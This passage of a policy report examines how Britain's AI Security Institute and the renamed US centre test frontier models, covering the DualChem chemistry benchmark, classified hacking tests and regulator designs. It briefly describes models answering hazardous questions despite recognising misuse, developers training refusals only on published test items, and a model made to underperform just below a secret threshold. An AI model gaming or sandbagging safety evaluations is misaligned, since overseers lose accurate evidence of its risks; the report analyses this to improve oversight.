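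Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would provide the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The plan's best feature is that ministers would set the limits, because they have the authority that European standards committees felt they lacked, and voters can remove them. But ministers would have to state the limits precisely enough to test. If they asked only for "appropriate" safety, the regulator would struggle to enforce it, as would an inspector applying Article 15 of the AI Act.

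In January 2025 the UK government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It had not introduced a bill by that December. In August 2026 Narayan said the government would consider compulsory testing if it proved necessary, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

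The British government took a firmer position in the autumn but still didn't commit to a regulator. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, quotes Narayan's promise to "legislate wherever necessary". The government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. That could close another of the gaps the committee identified, but it wouldn't give AISI access to a model.

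On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although this remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists independent checks on developers among four "guardrails" that Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on. It also announces that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. In the meantime, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing.

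### The American centre and its voluntary standards

The Biden administration created AISI's American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

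NIST had been working on AI standards before the centre existed. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary process standard with no pass marks. It organises a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The recruitment software company from earlier could use it to assign responsibility for risks, identify which applicants its software might harm, measure how well the software works for each group, and decide which problems to fix first.

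A voluntary standard can gain legal force when legislators refer to it. For example, a Texas law passed in 2025 offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations through an internal review, if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. A company that followed a good process but set a low pass mark might also qualify.

NIST also began a pilot project in 2025 to write standards faster by using "zero drafts". NIST staff write a first version of a standard, collect comments from anyone interested, and pass the result to a private standards organisation, whose members can then change it in the usual way. Early topics included how to document datasets and models, and how to test AI systems. The project lets people who lack the resources for years of committee meetings, a problem familiar to European consumer groups, comment before companies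 have settled on a text. But they have no say over later changes unless they join the committee.

### A small centre loses its voice

CAISI receives about $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million by counting half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. AISI's £66 million (nearly $90 million) is about six times that $15 million. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

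In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In May the Commerce Department took details of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

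Testing continued, according to Transformer's sources, but seems to have had little influence. The centre apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted access to Mythos and another model, Fable. But the decision to restrict access came mostly from a struggle between officials and business leaders close to the president. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their models at the time listed several flaws that AISI had found and none that the American centre had found. The centre may have reported some privately, but since it no longer publishes, outsiders can't tell.

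Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think a closer connection could bring the centre more influence and money. AISI has benefited from a similar connection through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI publishes much of its research, so other experts can check its advice against its evidence.

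### The DualChem benchmark

In autumn 2026 the American centre's partnership with Scale AI produced its first benchmark, a chemistry test called DualChem. It has 600 questions, such as how to carry out a chemical synthesis, whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 advanced models on the benchmark. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model got about 67% right. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that score is about four percentage points.

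The models' judgement was more worrying than their knowledge. They often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was, and they answered most questions even after recognising a possible harmful use. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Refusing every question would be no better, since most people who ask about chemical synthesis have ordinary reasons. A useful standard would need to limit both dangerous answers and needless refusals.

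Scale hopes the DualChem benchmark will show how much a model could help a novice. Measuring this directly would require a trial like the one in biology, but DualChem could help researchers decide which models to include.

The partnership gave a small agency access to skills it could hardly afford, and the government chose the subject. It also raises a question about Scale's independence, because Meta, which makes AI models, bought about 49% of Scale in 2025, and Scale would like to build similar tests for the government in other fields. The centre should therefore ask someone with no stake in any developer to check the questions and the scoring.

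### The classified tests under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives national security agencies the main role in testing AI models' hacking abilities. The agencies create classified tests and set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The government can then ask the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model is released to "trusted partners", a group meant to include firms that run critical infrastructure.

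The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, has authority to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. For example, if the tests missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and the NSA might not notice. An agency that sets its own threshold can also move it after seeing a result. The FDA's plans for medical devices are designed to prevent such changes.

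The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centres act as outside assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff. They don't depend on money from AI developers, but they aren't necessarily independent of the government. One candidate, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works for the NSA, so a centre with a different sponsor would be a better choice.

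By early August the White House had completed its framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies can decline to take part. The tests are classified, so the public can't find out what a model must be able to do to reach the threshold. If a company announced that its model had "passed", the claim would be almost impossible to interpret.

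### Which parts of a test to keep secret

Scale kept DualChem's data private because models learn widely distributed tests, its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop. Suppose a model could answer half of the 600 questions without having seen them, but its training data included 200 of them with their answers. It would get those 200 right and half of the other 400, for a score of 67%, the same as the best models.

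In that example, the model looks more dangerous than it is, but making a model look too safe is a worse error. If a developer trained its model to refuse all 600 published questions, the model would get a perfect safety score but might still answer other harmful questions. Some questions are also too dangerous to publish because they would point attackers towards a useful method.

When a test is secret, outsiders cannot find mistakes in it. Researchers had to read public benchmarks to discover that many did not clearly define what they measured. A government could reduce this problem by letting a few outside experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish old questions once it had replaced them.

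A testing body can keep its questions secret and still publish its methods, the number of questions and the overall results, since these don't teach a model the answers. It has a weaker reason to hide the threshold, which is that a developer who knew it could make the model underperform just enough to stay below it. But the threshold also reflects how much risk the government will accept, and people can't object to that limit if it is secret.

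### Adviser, regulator or both

Britain currently has the simplest design, an advisory body without powers. A company may be more willing to show an unfinished model to people who can't punish it, and AISI's staff sign strict confidentiality agreements. The arrangement also started quickly because it didn't have to wait for legislation. But it works best with companies that want to cooperate. A company with something to hide can refuse access, or accept a test and ignore the results.

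At the other extreme, the testers could work inside the regulator. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article that calls for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, proposes that AISI enforce the ban. Experts who found a serious flaw could act on it immediately, and the government wouldn't have to recruit two teams from a small pool of specialists. American car safety works similarly, with one agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets the national safety standards.

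A regulator may defend a decision it has already made. If AISI approved a model and later found a flaw it had missed, announcing the flaw would mean admitting its own mistake. This risk matters less for cars because anyone can read the crash results and challenge them. The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 combines both jobs with secrecy, so outsiders cannot challenge its results in the same way.

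Placing the adviser beside a regulator, as the Commons committee suggests, avoids much of this. Britain already does something similar in aviation, where one body investigates accidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, and another regulates airlines. Pilots can be more open with investigators who cannot take away their licences.

AI companies might still become more guarded if AISI passed everything it learned to a regulator, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator would have to repeat its tests. One solution would be for AISI to keep a flaw confidential if the company fixed it before release and AISI confirmed the fix, and to tell the regulator only about the flaws that remained. OpenAI would have had no reason to fear this rule over the flaws in GPT-5, since it fixed them all. A company that wanted to release a model with a dozen known flaws would have to justify this to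 a regulator that could block the release.

This would cost more than the current arrangement, because the regulator would need its own experts to understand AISI's evidence. IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a competing proposal from another parliamentary committee for a single statutory body to oversee AI across the whole supply chain. That would be simpler for the public and would cover discrimination as well as weapons. But if the same body handled complaints about hiring software and tests for biological weapons, it could easily neglect one of them. A small regulator that began with access to models, incident reports and unfixed flaws would be easier to staff.

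American legislators are considering a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license private organisations to audit AI developers. Licensing would be an improvement on New York City's bias audits, where anyone sufficiently independent can act as an auditor. Developers would need a licensed auditor, but they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations and could release a model unchanged after a bad audit.

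A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, which nobody has tried to do. The administration instead removed its director and stopped its publications while the testing continued. To prevent a repeat, the law would also have to require the centre to publish its results by a fixed date, with limited exceptions for information that would help an attacker.
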